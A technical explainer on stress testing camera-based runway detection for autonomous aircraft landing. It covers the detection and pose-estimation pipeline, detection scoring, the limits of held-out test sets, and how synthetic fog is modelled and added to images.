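# Stress testing of vision systems in fog, low sun and camera shake, with runway detection as the main case

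## How a camera-based landing system works

A camera-based landing system estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway from images taken by an onboard camera during the approach. A neural network finds the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation converts the runway's outline into a position. To stress test the system, engineers degrade its images by known amounts with fog, low sun or camera shake, and record how much degradation makes the output wrong. Planning or judging such a test requires knowing what the system outputs, how to score that output, and how small the runway appears in the images before they are degraded.

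### Why use a camera

Airliners can already land themselves, but only at airports with the right ground equipment. An instrument landing system (ILS) uses radio antennas near the runway to send two signals. The localizer shows how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the runway's centreline, and the glideslope shows how far it is above or below the descent path. Landing with no pilot input requires CAT III, the most exacting grade of ILS, and few airports can justify the cost. According to *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, an undated post from Airbus's research arm, Acubed, Airbus airliners use nearly 4,000 airports, of which fewer than 1,000 have any ILS and fewer than 100 have CAT III.

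Satellite navigation fills much of the gap, but its signals are faint by the time they reach an aircraft. A jammer drowns them out, and a spoofer broadcasts counterfeit signals that make the receiver report a false position. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) cites a Zurich researcher's count of around 900 affected flights a day.

When GPS is disrupted, whether an aircraft can land depends on the airport's other landing aids. On 9 November 2026, interference disrupted satellite-based approaches to Amsterdam Schiphol for about twenty minutes. UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) reported trouble on seven inbound flights and listed ILS among the fallbacks for such cases. All seven landed safely, using alternative systems according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026).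 Tartu, in Estonia, was less well equipped in the spring of 2024. Pravda Ukrainy's *Thousands of passenger flight signals jammed over war zones* reports that Finnair suspended its flights there after GPS disruption kept two aircraft from landing, and resumed them once the airport had installed aids that do not rely on GPS.

A camera needs no ground antennas or satellite signal, which makes it attractive for places like Tartu. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, treat it as a backup for when GPS or ILS is degraded, jammed or unavailable. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025), in *LARD*, were also motivated by the possibility that airlines will one day fly with a single pilot, who might not manage every task of a landing alone. But airports mostly install CAT III equipment because of low visibility, which also makes it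 harder for a camera to see, so a camera cannot simply replace the equipment it backs up.

### From image to position

The usual design has three stages, as described in *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), which presents the second version of an open dataset of runway images. First, a detector draws a box around the runway. The software then crops the image to that box, and a second network marks key features, typically the runway's four corners. Finally, a conventional calculation derives the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation) from the corners. Some systems merge the two networks. Theau and Ducoffe, for example, use YOLOv8-Pose, from the YOLO family of fast detectors, which outputs the box and corners in one pass.

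The pose calculation goes by the name of Perspective-n-Point (PnP). The real-world coordinates of the corners come from a database, and the focal length and distortion of the camera are known too. For any assumed pose one can therefore work out where the four corners ought to fall in the image. A solver adjusts the assumed pose until those points lie as close as possible to the corners that the network marked. As Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, write it, the solver minimises

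Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − project(ξᵢ, p, R)‖²

where yᵢ is a marked corner in pixels, ξᵢ the same corner in the real world, p the camera's position and R its rotation. They warn that at low altitude small pixel errors have a large effect on the answer. The system in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) weights the sum, so that corners with a large predicted uncertainty count for less.

The four runway corners supply eight numbers for six unknowns, three of position and three of orientation. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two spare numbers are enough to detect a fault in one corner but not in two at once. The calculation fails with fewer than three corners, which is a problem close to the runway, where the two near corners drop out of the frame. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn, 2026) uses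 real approach images that run from 6 km before the runway threshold to 1 km past it, and only 77.7% of its test images show three or more corners. Detecting the runway's edges as lines too raised the share of images with at least three well-placed features from 71.3% to 99.3%. The paper did not measure whether the lines improve the position estimate.

In a head-on view, moving forward shifts the runway's corners in nearly the same way as pitching the nose, so PnP estimates distance along the track less accurately than sideways or vertical position. Bruvik and colleagues simulated a random error of one pixel in each corner coordinate and calculated a protection level, a bound that the true error should exceed only with a very small probability, even if one corner has an undetected fault. At 2 km from the runway, the bound was over 700 m along the track, compared with 24 to 52 m sideways and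 vertically. When another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, the along-track bound fell below 140 m. Typical errors would be smaller than these bounds, which assume a sharp camera, 4,000 pixels wide with a long lens, and grow in proportion to the pixel error.

### Scoring one image

Suppose the aircraft is 2,500 m from the threshold and the image shows two parallel runways, both of which the detector should find. The true box around the left runway measures 16 by 28 pixels. The detector outputs three boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The box on the left runway has a confidence of 0.92, the one on a taxiway has 0.60 and the one on the right runway has 0.35.

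A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box reaches a set minimum, most commonly 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the predicted box on the left runway is the right size but sits two pixels too far to the right. The two boxes then share an area of 14 by 28 pixels and together cover 18 by 28, so the IoU is 0.78 and the prediction is a hit. In this example, the box on the right runway is also a hit.

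The operating point is the confidence cut-off above which the deployed detector reports an object. With a cut-off of 0.5, this detector reports the left runway and the taxiway. Its recall (the share of runways in the image that it finds) and its precision (the share of its reports that are correct) are both one half. At 0.25, the cut-off that Theau and Ducoffe use, recall rises to 1 and precision to two thirds.

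Mean average precision (mAP) avoids choosing a confidence cut-off. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) describe the standard method in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. It ranks the boxes by confidence, plots precision against recall while working down the list, and takes the area under the curve. In the example, precision is 1 up to a recall of one half and two thirds from there on, so the average precision is 0.83. (A real score pools the boxes of a whole test set. The "mean" is over classes of object, and here there is only one class.) The score is 0.83 whatever cut-off the aircraft uses, even though an aircraft with a cut-off of 0.5 finds only one of the two runways. Published figures are not always comparable. Bougacha and colleagues count only boxes with a confidence above 0.5, which would give the example image a score of 0.5.

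The minimum IoU matters just as much. One of the YOLOv8 detectors in LARD 2.0 scores 0.97 with a minimum of 0.5, 0.81 with a minimum of 0.75, and 0.70 under the stricter convention of averaging over minimums from 0.5 to 0.95.

Even a good IoU does not guarantee a usable crop. The box that slipped two pixels to the right has cut off the runway's near left corner, and the next network cannot mark a corner that is missing from its input. Zouzou and colleagues measured how often this happens by counting a box as correct only if it also enclosed the entire runway. Under this criterion, two detectors with mAPs of 97% and 98% scored about 1%. The criterion is strict because a box fails even if it is only a fraction of a pixel short. With some tolerance for small shortfalls, the same detectors scored around 50%. Enlarging every box by roughly 7 to 12 pixels on each side, a margin learned from separate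 data, raised the strict score to between 53% and 57%.

A landing system can thus go wrong in ways that one detection score does not separate:

- **A missed runway.** No box on the runway clears the cut-off. If nothing else clears it either, there is no position estimate, and the crew or another instrument has to take over. Recall measures this.
- **A false runway.** Theau and Ducoffe's system passes on only the most confident box, so the taxiway in the example does no harm while the left runway leads by 0.92 to 0.60. If glare pulls the runway's confidence below 0.60, the solver will match the corners of a taxiway to the coordinates of a runway and return a position all the same.
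- **Misplaced corners.** The box is fine and the detection score perfect, but the corners are a few pixels off and the position is wrong by much more. On 1,000 images from LARD 2.0, Theau and Ducoffe found a median position error of about 70 m with the labelled corners and about 201 m with the corners that their network predicted.

A missed runway is probably the least harmful of these failures, because it is obvious. A stress test that measures only recall would not detect misplaced corners.

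### The operational design domain

A camera-based landing system only has to work within its operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions it is meant to handle. These conditions include the geometry of the approach, the kinds of airport and runway, the time of day and the weather. For an airliner, a failure at 8° of bank would matter far more than one at 45°, which would normally be outside the ODD.

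LARD 2.0 defines its operational design domain (ODD) as the part of the approach from 6,000 m to 280 m before the landing threshold, the line at the start of the runway. The aircraft must be within 3° of the centreline on either side, as seen from the threshold. Its vertical path angle must be between 1.8° and 5.2°, measured from a point 305 m further along the runway. Because these limits are angles, the permitted space narrows as the aircraft gets closer. At 6,000 m, it extends about 314 m to each side and covers heights from about 198 to 574 m. At 280 m, it extends 15 m to each side and covers heights from 18 to 53 m.

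The limits on roll and yaw also tighten. Roll may reach 30° either way between 6,000 and 4,500 m, 15° from there to 2,500 m, and 10° after that. Yaw may reach 24° until 2,500 m and 18.5° after that, while pitch stays between 15° nose-down and 5° nose-up throughout. The roll limits fit how airliners fly. Theau and Ducoffe note that airliners rarely bank beyond 30° in standard operations, and associate 10° to 15° with heavy turbulence and tight manoeuvres. LARD 2.0 includes only optimal weather conditions.

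A detector can still find some runways outside its ODD. If the two parallel runways are 200 m apart and the aircraft is lined up with the left one, the right one is 4.6° off to the side, outside the cone. The ordinary mAP would count a correct box on it as a false alarm. Bougacha and colleagues therefore add an "Extended ODD" for cases within twice the normal limits, and an extended mAP that counts whichever of these borderline runways give the detector its best score. A detector trained only on runways inside the ODD still found more than half of the borderline ones. The ODD's limits therefore don't mark where detection fails, which only a test can establish.

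### How large the runway appears

LARD 2.0's images are 1,024 pixels square with a 60° field of view. Half the image is 512 pixels and spans 30°, so the focal length is 512 / tan 30°, or about 887 pixels. An object of width W at distance d spans 887 × W / d pixels. The table shows the results for a runway 45 m wide and 3 km long, seen by a level camera on an aircraft following a 3° descent path along the centreline.

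| Distance to threshold | Runway width in image | Box height | Distance error from one pixel of width | IoU after a three-pixel sideways slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 7 px | 16 px | about 900 m | 0.38 |
| 2,500 m | 16 px | 28 px | about 160 m | 0.68 |
| 280 m | 142 px | 89 px | about 2 m | 0.96 |

The distance error assumes that distance is judged by the runway's width alone, and it grows with the square of the distance. PnP uses all four corners, so the column only indicates the scale of the difference between near and far. IoU depends just as strongly on distance. An error of three pixels turns a detection into a miss at 6,000 m but would be unnoticeable at 280 m.

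The effect of a stressor, a condition such as fog or shake that degrades the image, also depends on distance. Blur that smears each point over seven pixels is as wide as the whole runway at 6,000 m but only a twentieth of its width at 280 m. The claim that a detector "tolerates seven pixels of blur" is therefore meaningless without the distance. Averaging over the approach does not help, because the average depends on the mix of distances in the test set. LARD 2.0 draws ten random poses from each of its three segments for every runway, so roughly a third of its images come from beyond 4,500 m, where a 45 m runway spans fewer than nine pixels. The same detector would probably appear more robust to the same blur on a test set with more close-range images.

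The runway's width in pixels also depends on the camera. Bruvik and colleagues simulated one with a focal length of about 7,350 pixels, which would make the runway at 6,000 m 55 pixels wide instead of 7. Shrinking an image makes the runway narrower in pixels. Zouzou and colleagues fed their detectors images of 640 by 640 pixels, and in a LARD 2.0 image at that size, the distant runway would be about 4 pixels wide. Stress test results need to include both the distance and the focal length at the network's input, or readers can't apply them to other aircraft.

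## Why a good score on a held-out test set is not enough

Developers usually judge a runway detector by its score on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled images kept out of training. The score estimates how well the detector would do, on average, on new images from the same source in the same proportions. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) call this a narrow guarantee in *Accuracy on the Line*, because it covers only new images from the same distribution as the test set.

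If a share p_c of the runways in the test set appears in condition c, and the detector finds a share r_c of those, its overall recall is

R = Σ_c p_c r_c

The people who build the test set choose the weights p_c, deliberately or not. They also decide how many independent cases are used to estimate each r_c. A high R can therefore mislead even when it is calculated correctly.

### Conditions the test set leaves out

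A condition that appears in none of the test images has no effect on the score. LARD 2.0 has about 110,000 images, but none show fog because the dataset includes only optimal weather. A detector would get the same LARD 2.0 score whether its recall in fog was 0.95 or 0.05.

Bougacha and colleagues kept the weather fine in all their images to make their five image sources easier to compare. Three of the sources are virtual globes, which drape satellite photographs over a model of the terrain and cannot simulate clouds or changing weather. The other two are flight simulators, which can produce bad weather, and the team plans to use them for images with clouds, varied weather and night lighting.

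The omission matters because detectors can lose accuracy as images degrade. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested four recent detectors, three of them from the YOLO family, on increasingly corrupted images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. As the corruption became more severe, all four detectors' mAP fell steadily from their scores on clean images.

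A change of image source can make a detector perform worse even in fine weather. When Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on images from the X-Plane simulator, it did well on held-out X-Plane images but poorly on images from every other source. A developer who had only the X-Plane test set would have seen a good score and missed the poor performance on other sources.

### Rare conditions in an average

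Suppose 2% of the images in a test set show fog, and each image shows one runway. A detector finds 99% of the runways in clear air and 40% of those in fog. Its overall recall is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.978. In a set of 1,000 images, it misses about 10 of the 980 runways in clear air and 12 of the 20 in fog. A detector that misses 2.2% of runways in both conditions would have the same overall recall.

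The two detectors would behave very differently on an aircraft. Scattered misses do little harm if the detector finds the runway again in the next frame. Fog can last for the whole approach, so misses in fog would be concentrated in a few flights. An average over all driving can likewise hide failures in poor visibility. The US investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software concerns crashes in reduced visibility.

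Overall recall can rise while recall in fog falls. If an update raises recall in clear air from 0.99 to 0.995 but cuts recall in fog from 0.40 to 0.20, overall recall rises slightly, to 0.979. A developer who compared only the overall figures would install the update.

### Few independent approaches

Fritsch and colleagues trained a network to detect runway edges as well as corners and tested it on 683 real images. The images came from only 38 approaches to 10 airports, about 18 per approach. Images from one approach share a runway, weather, light and camera, so a detector that succeeds on one will probably succeed on the next.

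The study scored images and did not count failed approaches. But even if a detector had completed all 38 approaches without a failure, the tester could rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 7.6%, or about one approach in 13. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of 38 successes in a row is (1 − f)³⁸, which drops to 5% when f is 7.6%. Treating the 683 images as independent would give an upper bound of 0.44%, which is 17 times too low. If failures depended mainly on the airport, there would be only 10 independent cases and the bound would be 26%.

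The outcomes of images from the same approach are usually correlated, but not perfectly. If the correlation between two such outcomes is ρ, then 683 images in groups of 18 give about as much information as 683 / (1 + 17ρ) independent images. With ρ at 0.5, that is 72.

The evidence for any single condition is even weaker. Fritsch and colleagues used images taken at night and in a range of weather, but their results are averaged over all of these conditions. If four of the 38 approaches had been in fog and all four had succeeded, that would still be compatible with a failure rate in fog of up to 53%.

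A test set can contain many images but cover few distinct situations. The LARD 2.0 test set contains 53,610 labelled runways within the operational design domain, but they come from only about 130 airports. Many of them also show the same pose, rendered from up to five image sources. These repeats are useful for comparing the sources but add little evidence about how the detector would perform on a new runway.

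### Leakage between training and test images

Two frames taken half a second apart on the same approach are almost identical, and a random split will often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The detector can then score well by recognising a particular runway, its hangars or a nearby coastline. Such a score overstates how well the detector would do at an unfamiliar airport.

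Splitting the images by approach gets rid of the near-copies, but the same airport can still appear on both sides, so splitting by airport is safer. Fritsch and colleagues trained on 95 airports, used 10 others for validation (checking progress during development) and tested on another 10. Bougacha and colleagues reserved about half of their airports for testing. Stress tests need the same care, because adding fog to a training image does not make it independent of the training set.

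Information can also leak through the developers' choices. Each time they compare several versions on the test set and keep the best, they fit the design slightly to that set, and the winning score becomes a little too high.

### How scores fell on real and difficult images

The runway dataset LARD offers a concrete case, though the main results date from 2024. The first version, which Ducoffe and colleagues released in 2023, limited its main task to clear daylight. Its test set was broader. It had 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways at 40 airports that were absent from the training set, and 103 real images of 38 runways, taken from landing videos and labelled by hand. (The paper gives a total of 2,315, which is nine fewer than the sum.)

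The real images fell into three groups: nominal cases, edge cases and a "domain adaptation" group. The last group deliberately showed five runways that were also in the training set. If the score still drops on these runways, the likely cause is the change from synthetic to real images.

A later release had more than 1,800 real images. In *YOLO-RWY*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2024) built a YOLOv8-based runway detector for fixed-wing drones, trained it only on synthetic images, and used this release to test it. The edge cases included rain, snow, fog, backlight and low light. The table gives mAP averaged over minimum IoUs from 0.5 to 0.95.

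| Detector | Synthetic | Real, nominal | Real, edge cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (baseline) | 0.754 | 0.586 | 0.348 |
| YOLO-RWY | 0.760 | 0.611 | 0.413 |

The baseline lost more than half of its synthetic score on the edge cases. Bad conditions explain only part of that loss, because the real images also differ from the synthetic ones in their cameras and labelling. The drop from nominal to edge cases is a better guide to the effect of conditions, although those two sets also contain different scenes. The edge-case score pools fog, snow and backlight without accounting for severity, so it can't be used to derive a visibility limit.

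Averaging over distance also hid the baseline's weakness far from the runway. On nominal images taken 80 to 160 seconds before landing, YOLO-RWY scored 683% higher than the baseline. Since no score can exceed 1, the baseline must have scored less than 0.13 on these images, compared with 0.586 on the full nominal set.

The scores on the real test sets are probably a little too high, because Li and colleagues compared results on those sets to choose how often to apply augmentation, which randomly distorts training images with effects such as fog, sun flare and blur. This is the kind of leakage through design choices described above. Further training that included the nominal real images raised the edge-case score from 0.413 to about 0.58, so part of the original weakness came from a lack of real images in training.

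Later work has broadened the data but has not reported results separately by weather. LARD 2.0 covers 260 airports, but its tests by distance, weather and time of day are still only planned. Bougacha and colleagues also cite the 2024 Runway Landing Dataset, which was built mainly with X-Plane and includes diverse weather. Its task is to outline the runway pixel by pixel, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in the table.

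### Would a larger, stratified test set be enough?

One remedy is to collect more landing approaches, group them by condition, such as "night" or "fog", and report a score for each group. Poor results in one condition are then no longer hidden in an overall average. With enough approaches in each group, this also solves the problem of too few independent cases. Developers should do it wherever they have the data.

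But the number of strata grows quickly. Three bands of distance, four kinds of weather, three kinds of lighting and three levels of camera shake make 108 combinations. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% in one combination takes 59 independent approaches without a failure, so covering all of them would take 6,372. The dataset of Fritsch and colleagues has 308 approaches, including those used for training.

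Images of severe conditions are also the hardest to collect. The real images in LARD came from landing videos, and a person had to mark the runway's four corners in each one. This can't be done when fog hides the corners. Unless the labels come from the aircraft's recorded position, the most difficult images will tend to be left out, and the "fog" subset will be easier than real fog.

Even when a stratum contains enough images, its overall recall doesn't show how detection varies within it. A recall of 0.40 in fog could mean that the detector finds 80% of runways in thin fog and none in thick fog, or 40% in both. An operator needs to know the visibility at which detection fails. A stress test can find this by applying several severities of fog to the same image. Because the runway, distance and camera stay the same, any change in the output must come from the fog. This advantage depends on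 the artificial fog being realistic, and checking that requires real foggy images, so a stratified test set is still useful alongside a stress test.

### Does clean accuracy predict robustness?

The detectors that do best on ordinary images may also do best in fog. If so, developers could concentrate on the score on ordinary images and expect robustness to improve as well.

Miller and colleagues found strong support for this idea. They tested more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, which name what an image shows without locating it, and plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary held-out images against its accuracy on altered or unfamiliar ones. With simulated fog on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, 790 models lay almost exactly on a line, with an R² of 0.990 (1 is a perfect fit). For changes in brightness, R² was 0.940. For 39 models on a task closer to landing,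 estimating the pose of objects under altered lighting and textures, it was 0.975.

The lines are straight only after a transformation. An accuracy becomes a number of standard deviations, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. To explain the pattern, Miller and colleagues analyse a simple case in which images of two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. A change in conditions multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and may also push them in a random direction, which matters little when there are many dimensions. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary through the midpoint,

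Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the change) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy)

Fog loosely resembles a reduction in α, because it lowers the contrast between a runway and its surroundings. If α/γ is 0.5, a classifier with 99% accuracy on clean images would have 88% in fog, and one with 99.9% would have 94%. Cutting the clean errors to a tenth would only halve the errors in fog. Thicker fog would make α/γ smaller, and the only way to measure that ratio is to test in fog. So even if clean accuracy and fog accuracy were perfectly correlated, a developer could use clean scores to rank detectors but not to tell whether any of them is good enough in fog.

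The correlation is not always this strong. R² fell to 0.44 when Miller and colleagues added random noise independently to each pixel, but rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the images. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. Near-copies among the test images may explain part of this spread. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, building a test set from many variants of a few images made the results scatter much more.

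Models that perform better on familiar data sometimes perform worse on unfamiliar data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in several datasets, which they describe in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They warn that researchers who select models by their held-out score will miss the most robust ones in such cases.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that averaging conceals many of these reversals. They trained thousands of classifiers and searched the unfamiliar test images for subsets on which the models that did better on familiar images did worse. In a wildlife camera dataset, the correlation between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy was 0.89 across all 6,122 images from a new camera location, but −0.77 on a subset of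 up to 1,000 of them. The subset included partly hidden animals and infrared images, whereas the images left out were more like the training data, such as a bobcat in the centre of a daylight photograph. In a collection of chest X-rays, the correlation was negative on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images.

A search for negative correlations might turn some up by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation. The effect varied a good deal, and in one dataset of photographs and drawings the negative subset made up only 6% of the images. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and argues that the familiar positive correlation appears because many benchmarks leave out the changes that would expose a model's reliance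 on misleading shortcuts.

This evidence on reversals comes from classifiers, but detectors show similar exceptions. *COCO-O* (2023) tested object detectors on naturally occurring changes in images. Training on images with altered artistic styles improved a detector's performance on the changed images but lowered its mAP on clean images by 0.7 points. A different training method improved both. A developer who looked only at the clean scores would have rejected the first method despite its benefit.

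Runway detectors can show the same conflict. Li and colleagues trained YOLO-RWY at 640 pixels and at 1,280 pixels, then ran both versions on images 1,280 pixels wide. The larger training size raised the synthetic score from 0.785 to 0.848 but lowered the edge-case score from 0.517 to 0.489. Augmentation lowered the baseline's synthetic score from 0.754 to 0.749 but raised its edge-case score from 0.348 to 0.381. Five of eight attention modules (add-ons that help a network weigh different parts of an image) lowered every real score while leaving the synthetic score about the same or slightly better.

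Some of these differences could be noise. When Fritsch and colleagues retrained their networks from different random starting points, the average precision had a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.014. Their scores measure corners and lines, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the 0.005 drop in the synthetic score means little. The edge-case changes of around 0.03 are harder to dismiss as noise. It is reasonable to use clean accuracy as a first guide to which detectors are worth testing, but risky to rely on it when choosing between the last few.

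### What a held-out set is good for

A held-out test is easy to repeat, and it is enough to reject a detector that misses runways in clear daylight. If no airport appears in both the training and test sets, the test also shows whether the detector has learned what runways look like in general or only the ones it was trained on. Repeating the test after each software update can reveal new faults in ordinary conditions.

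The held-out test also provides the baseline for a stress test. If a detector misses a runway in the original image, testers can't attribute a miss in the foggy version to the fog. They therefore need the clean result for every image as well as the average, and should count the runways that the detector had already missed separately. They should also record which approach and airport each image came from, so that they don't treat a thousand foggy versions of 38 approaches as a thousand independent cases.

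## Testing in fog

*PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of runway approaches, built partly because flight testers cannot produce bad visibility on demand or repeat it exactly. Most fog tests avoid this problem by adding artificial fog to clear images. The usual method applies a single equation to every pixel, and its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the distances it uses.

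### Why fog hides a runway

The water droplets in fog scatter some of the light travelling from the runway towards the camera, so less of it arrives. They also scatter daylight into the camera, which makes the scene look greyer. Both effects grow with distance, until the runway and the grass beside it look the same grey.

The standard model expresses this as

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

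J is the brightness of a pixel in clear air, and I is its brightness in fog. The distance from the camera to whatever the pixel shows is d, in metres. The attenuation coefficient β measures how dense the fog is, in units of "per metre". The transmission t is the share of light that gets through the fog, and the airlight A is the brightness of fog so deep that nothing else is visible.

If the runway has brightness J₁ and the grass next to it J₂, their difference in fog is (J₁ − J₂)t, because the airlight adds the same amount to both. So t is also the fraction of the contrast that remains.

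Meteorologists measure fog by its meteorological optical range, the distance at which t falls to 5%. Setting exp(−β × range) to 0.05 gives a range of 2.996/β. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) used this conversion to add fog to street scenes. On an approach with an optical range of 5,000 m, β is about 0.0006 per metre. The table shows how much of the runway's contrast remains at several distances.

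| Optical range | Runway 6,000 m away | 3,000 m | 1,000 m | 280 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 m | 17% | 41% | 74% | 92% |
| 5,000 m | 3% | 17% | 55% | 85% |
| 1,000 m | none | 0.01% | 5% | 43% |
| 300 m | none | none | under 0.01% | 6% |

Fog officially begins when the optical range drops below 1,000 m, so a range of 5,000 m counts as haze. Haze is still enough to hide a distant runway. In an ordinary image with 256 grey levels, a runway that is 40 levels brighter than the grass in clear air is only about one level brighter when 3% of that contrast remains. In fog, the runway stays hidden until roughly the last kilometre of the approach.

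A test plan should therefore match the visibility to the distance. Every detector will fail on a runway 6,000 m away in fog with an optical range of 1,000 m, so testing that case gives no useful information. Optical ranges from five times the distance to the runway (55% of the contrast left) down to two thirds of that distance (1% left) cover the conditions in which detectors are likely to differ.

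### Optical range and runway visual range

Pilots use a different measure, runway visual range (RVR), which is the distance over which a pilot on the centreline can see the runway's surface markings or its lights. Lights are usually visible from further away than markings. A lamp of L candela produces an illuminance of L × exp(−βd) / d² lux at distance d, and an observer can see it if the illuminance exceeds some minimum.

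In fog with an optical range of 500 m, a lamp of 10,000 candela is visible from about 830 m by day, if the observer needs 10⁻⁴ lux to see it, and from about 1,420 m at night, if 10⁻⁶ lux is enough. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) therefore recommends that any visual range based on lights be given with their intensity, as RVR is. A detector that fails at an optical range of 500 m has not failed at an RVR of 500 m, so anyone who compares a test result with an airport's landing minimum has to convert one figure into the other.

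"Visibility" is also ambiguous unless it is defined. The sensors at most weather stations measure optical range with the 5% rule, according to the UK Met Office's *How we measure visibility*. *AIR-VIEW* (Mourning, Wang and Murray, 2025) quotes the international aviation definition, which is based on how far away an observer can recognise a black object or see lamps of around 1,000 candela. IALA's *Meteorological Visibility*, a dictionary entry for marine navigators, mentions a second convention that uses a 2% contrast limit instead of 5%. This changes the formula from 3.0/β to 3.9/β, which makes the stated visibility about 30% longer for the same fog.

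### Making a foggy image

The tester starts from an image in which the detector finds the runway. The air should be as clear as possible, because any haze in the photograph adds to the new fog. If the photograph was taken in 20 km visibility and the tester adds fog with a visibility of 5 km, the resulting visibility is 4 km.

The next input is the distance to the object in every pixel. This is easier to calculate for runway images than for most, because the camera's position and the runway's coordinates are known and the ground around an airport is fairly flat. A simulator can export the distances directly. Fog acts along the line of sight, but many datasets store depth perpendicular to the image plane, as *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) warns. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) converts this depth to line-of-sight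 distance before adding fog. In a LARD 2.0 image, skipping the conversion would make distances 13% too short at the middle of each side and 23% too short in the corners.

The chosen optical range determines the coefficient β. *SynFog* (2024), a set of simulated road scenes, uses values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre for ranges of 600, 300 and 150 m.

Simulating fog requires choosing the airlight's brightness and colour. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, found that copying the airlight from a clear sky produces blue fog. Real fog is nearly neutral because its droplets are large enough to scatter all colours about equally. They analysed more than 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog and limited the airlight to between 0.64 and 0.86 on a scale where white is 1, with the same value for red, green and blue.

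The equation then gives the new brightness of each pixel. Nothing has moved, so the boxes and corner labels from the clear image remain correct, even where no human could find the runway. This avoids the labelling problem with real foggy photographs.

This last step can distort the result in two ways. The equation describes light, but ordinary image files store brightness on a nonlinear scale, so applying it directly to pixel values is an approximation. The equation also multiplies the clear photograph's sensor noise by t, whereas a real camera adds noise after the light has passed through the fog. When only 3% of the contrast is left, a real image is therefore noisier than the artificial one, and a test without added noise will probably overstate the detector's performance.

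### Wrong distances

If the tester gives every pixel the same distance, the result is an even grey wash. *CD-COCO* (2023), a collection of distorted everyday photographs, scales its fog mask by depth because an even mask looked unrealistic. In runway images, an even wash also hides the fact that the far corners vanish first. From 2,500 m before the threshold, the far end of a 3 km runway is 5,500 m away. With an optical range of 5,000 m, the near corners keep 22% of their contrast and the far corners 4%. Losing both far corners leaves only two, and the position calculation needs at least three.

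Where no measured distances exist, testers estimate them from the image with a neural network. An error in distance has the same effect as an equal error in fog thickness, so a runway placed 20% too far away gets fog that is 20% too thick. Mohamed and Huang compared two methods on road scenes. Within 120 m, the method that filled the gaps between laser measurements had a typical error of 1.9 m, compared with 3.9 m for the other. But it placed the sky 40 to 50 m away, so the sky stayed clear while the cars in front of it disappeared. They therefore chose the other method, which places the sky thousands of metres away.

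They also argue that errors beyond 1,000 m hardly matter because fog hides everything there, which is reasonable for road fog but not for an approach in haze. With an optical range of 5,000 m, an object keeps 26% of its contrast at 2,224 m and 0.2% at 10,000 m. Their network gave both distances for different parts of the same sky. A fog generator built for street scenes needs checking at aviation distances before anyone uses it on runways.

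Some networks give only relative distances, with no unit. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) used one to add fog to images of small drones. Their β runs from 0.4 to 3.6, while a well-known set of foggy street scenes, with distances in metres, uses 0.005 to 0.02. They caution that β values can't be compared across studies.

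### Layers, patches and lamps

The equation assumes that fog is equally thick everywhere. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* calls this a strong assumption but considers the images good substitutes for real fog if the transmission is accurate. The assumption may well hold on a street, where most objects are within about a hundred metres. It is less likely to hold for a camera on approach, which looks through kilometres of air at a shallow angle, because fog often lies in a layer near the ground.

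In layered fog, βd becomes the sum of β over every metre of the line of sight. WMO's *Observation of Clouds* treats vertical visibility the same way, as the height at which the sum reaches about 3, which again corresponds to the 5% rule.

If a fog layer is 60 m deep, with an optical range of 1,000 m inside it and clear air above, a camera above the layer looking down at 3° sees the runway through about 1,150 m of fog, which leaves 3% of the contrast. The contrast is the same from 6,000 m away as from 2,000 m, because the aircraft is above the layer at both distances. Fog of the same density along the whole path would leave almost no contrast at 6,000 m and 0.25% at 2,000 m, though a sensor on the ground would report 1,000 m in either case. A pilot looking straight down through the 60 m layer would see 84% of the contrast and might think the fog harmless.

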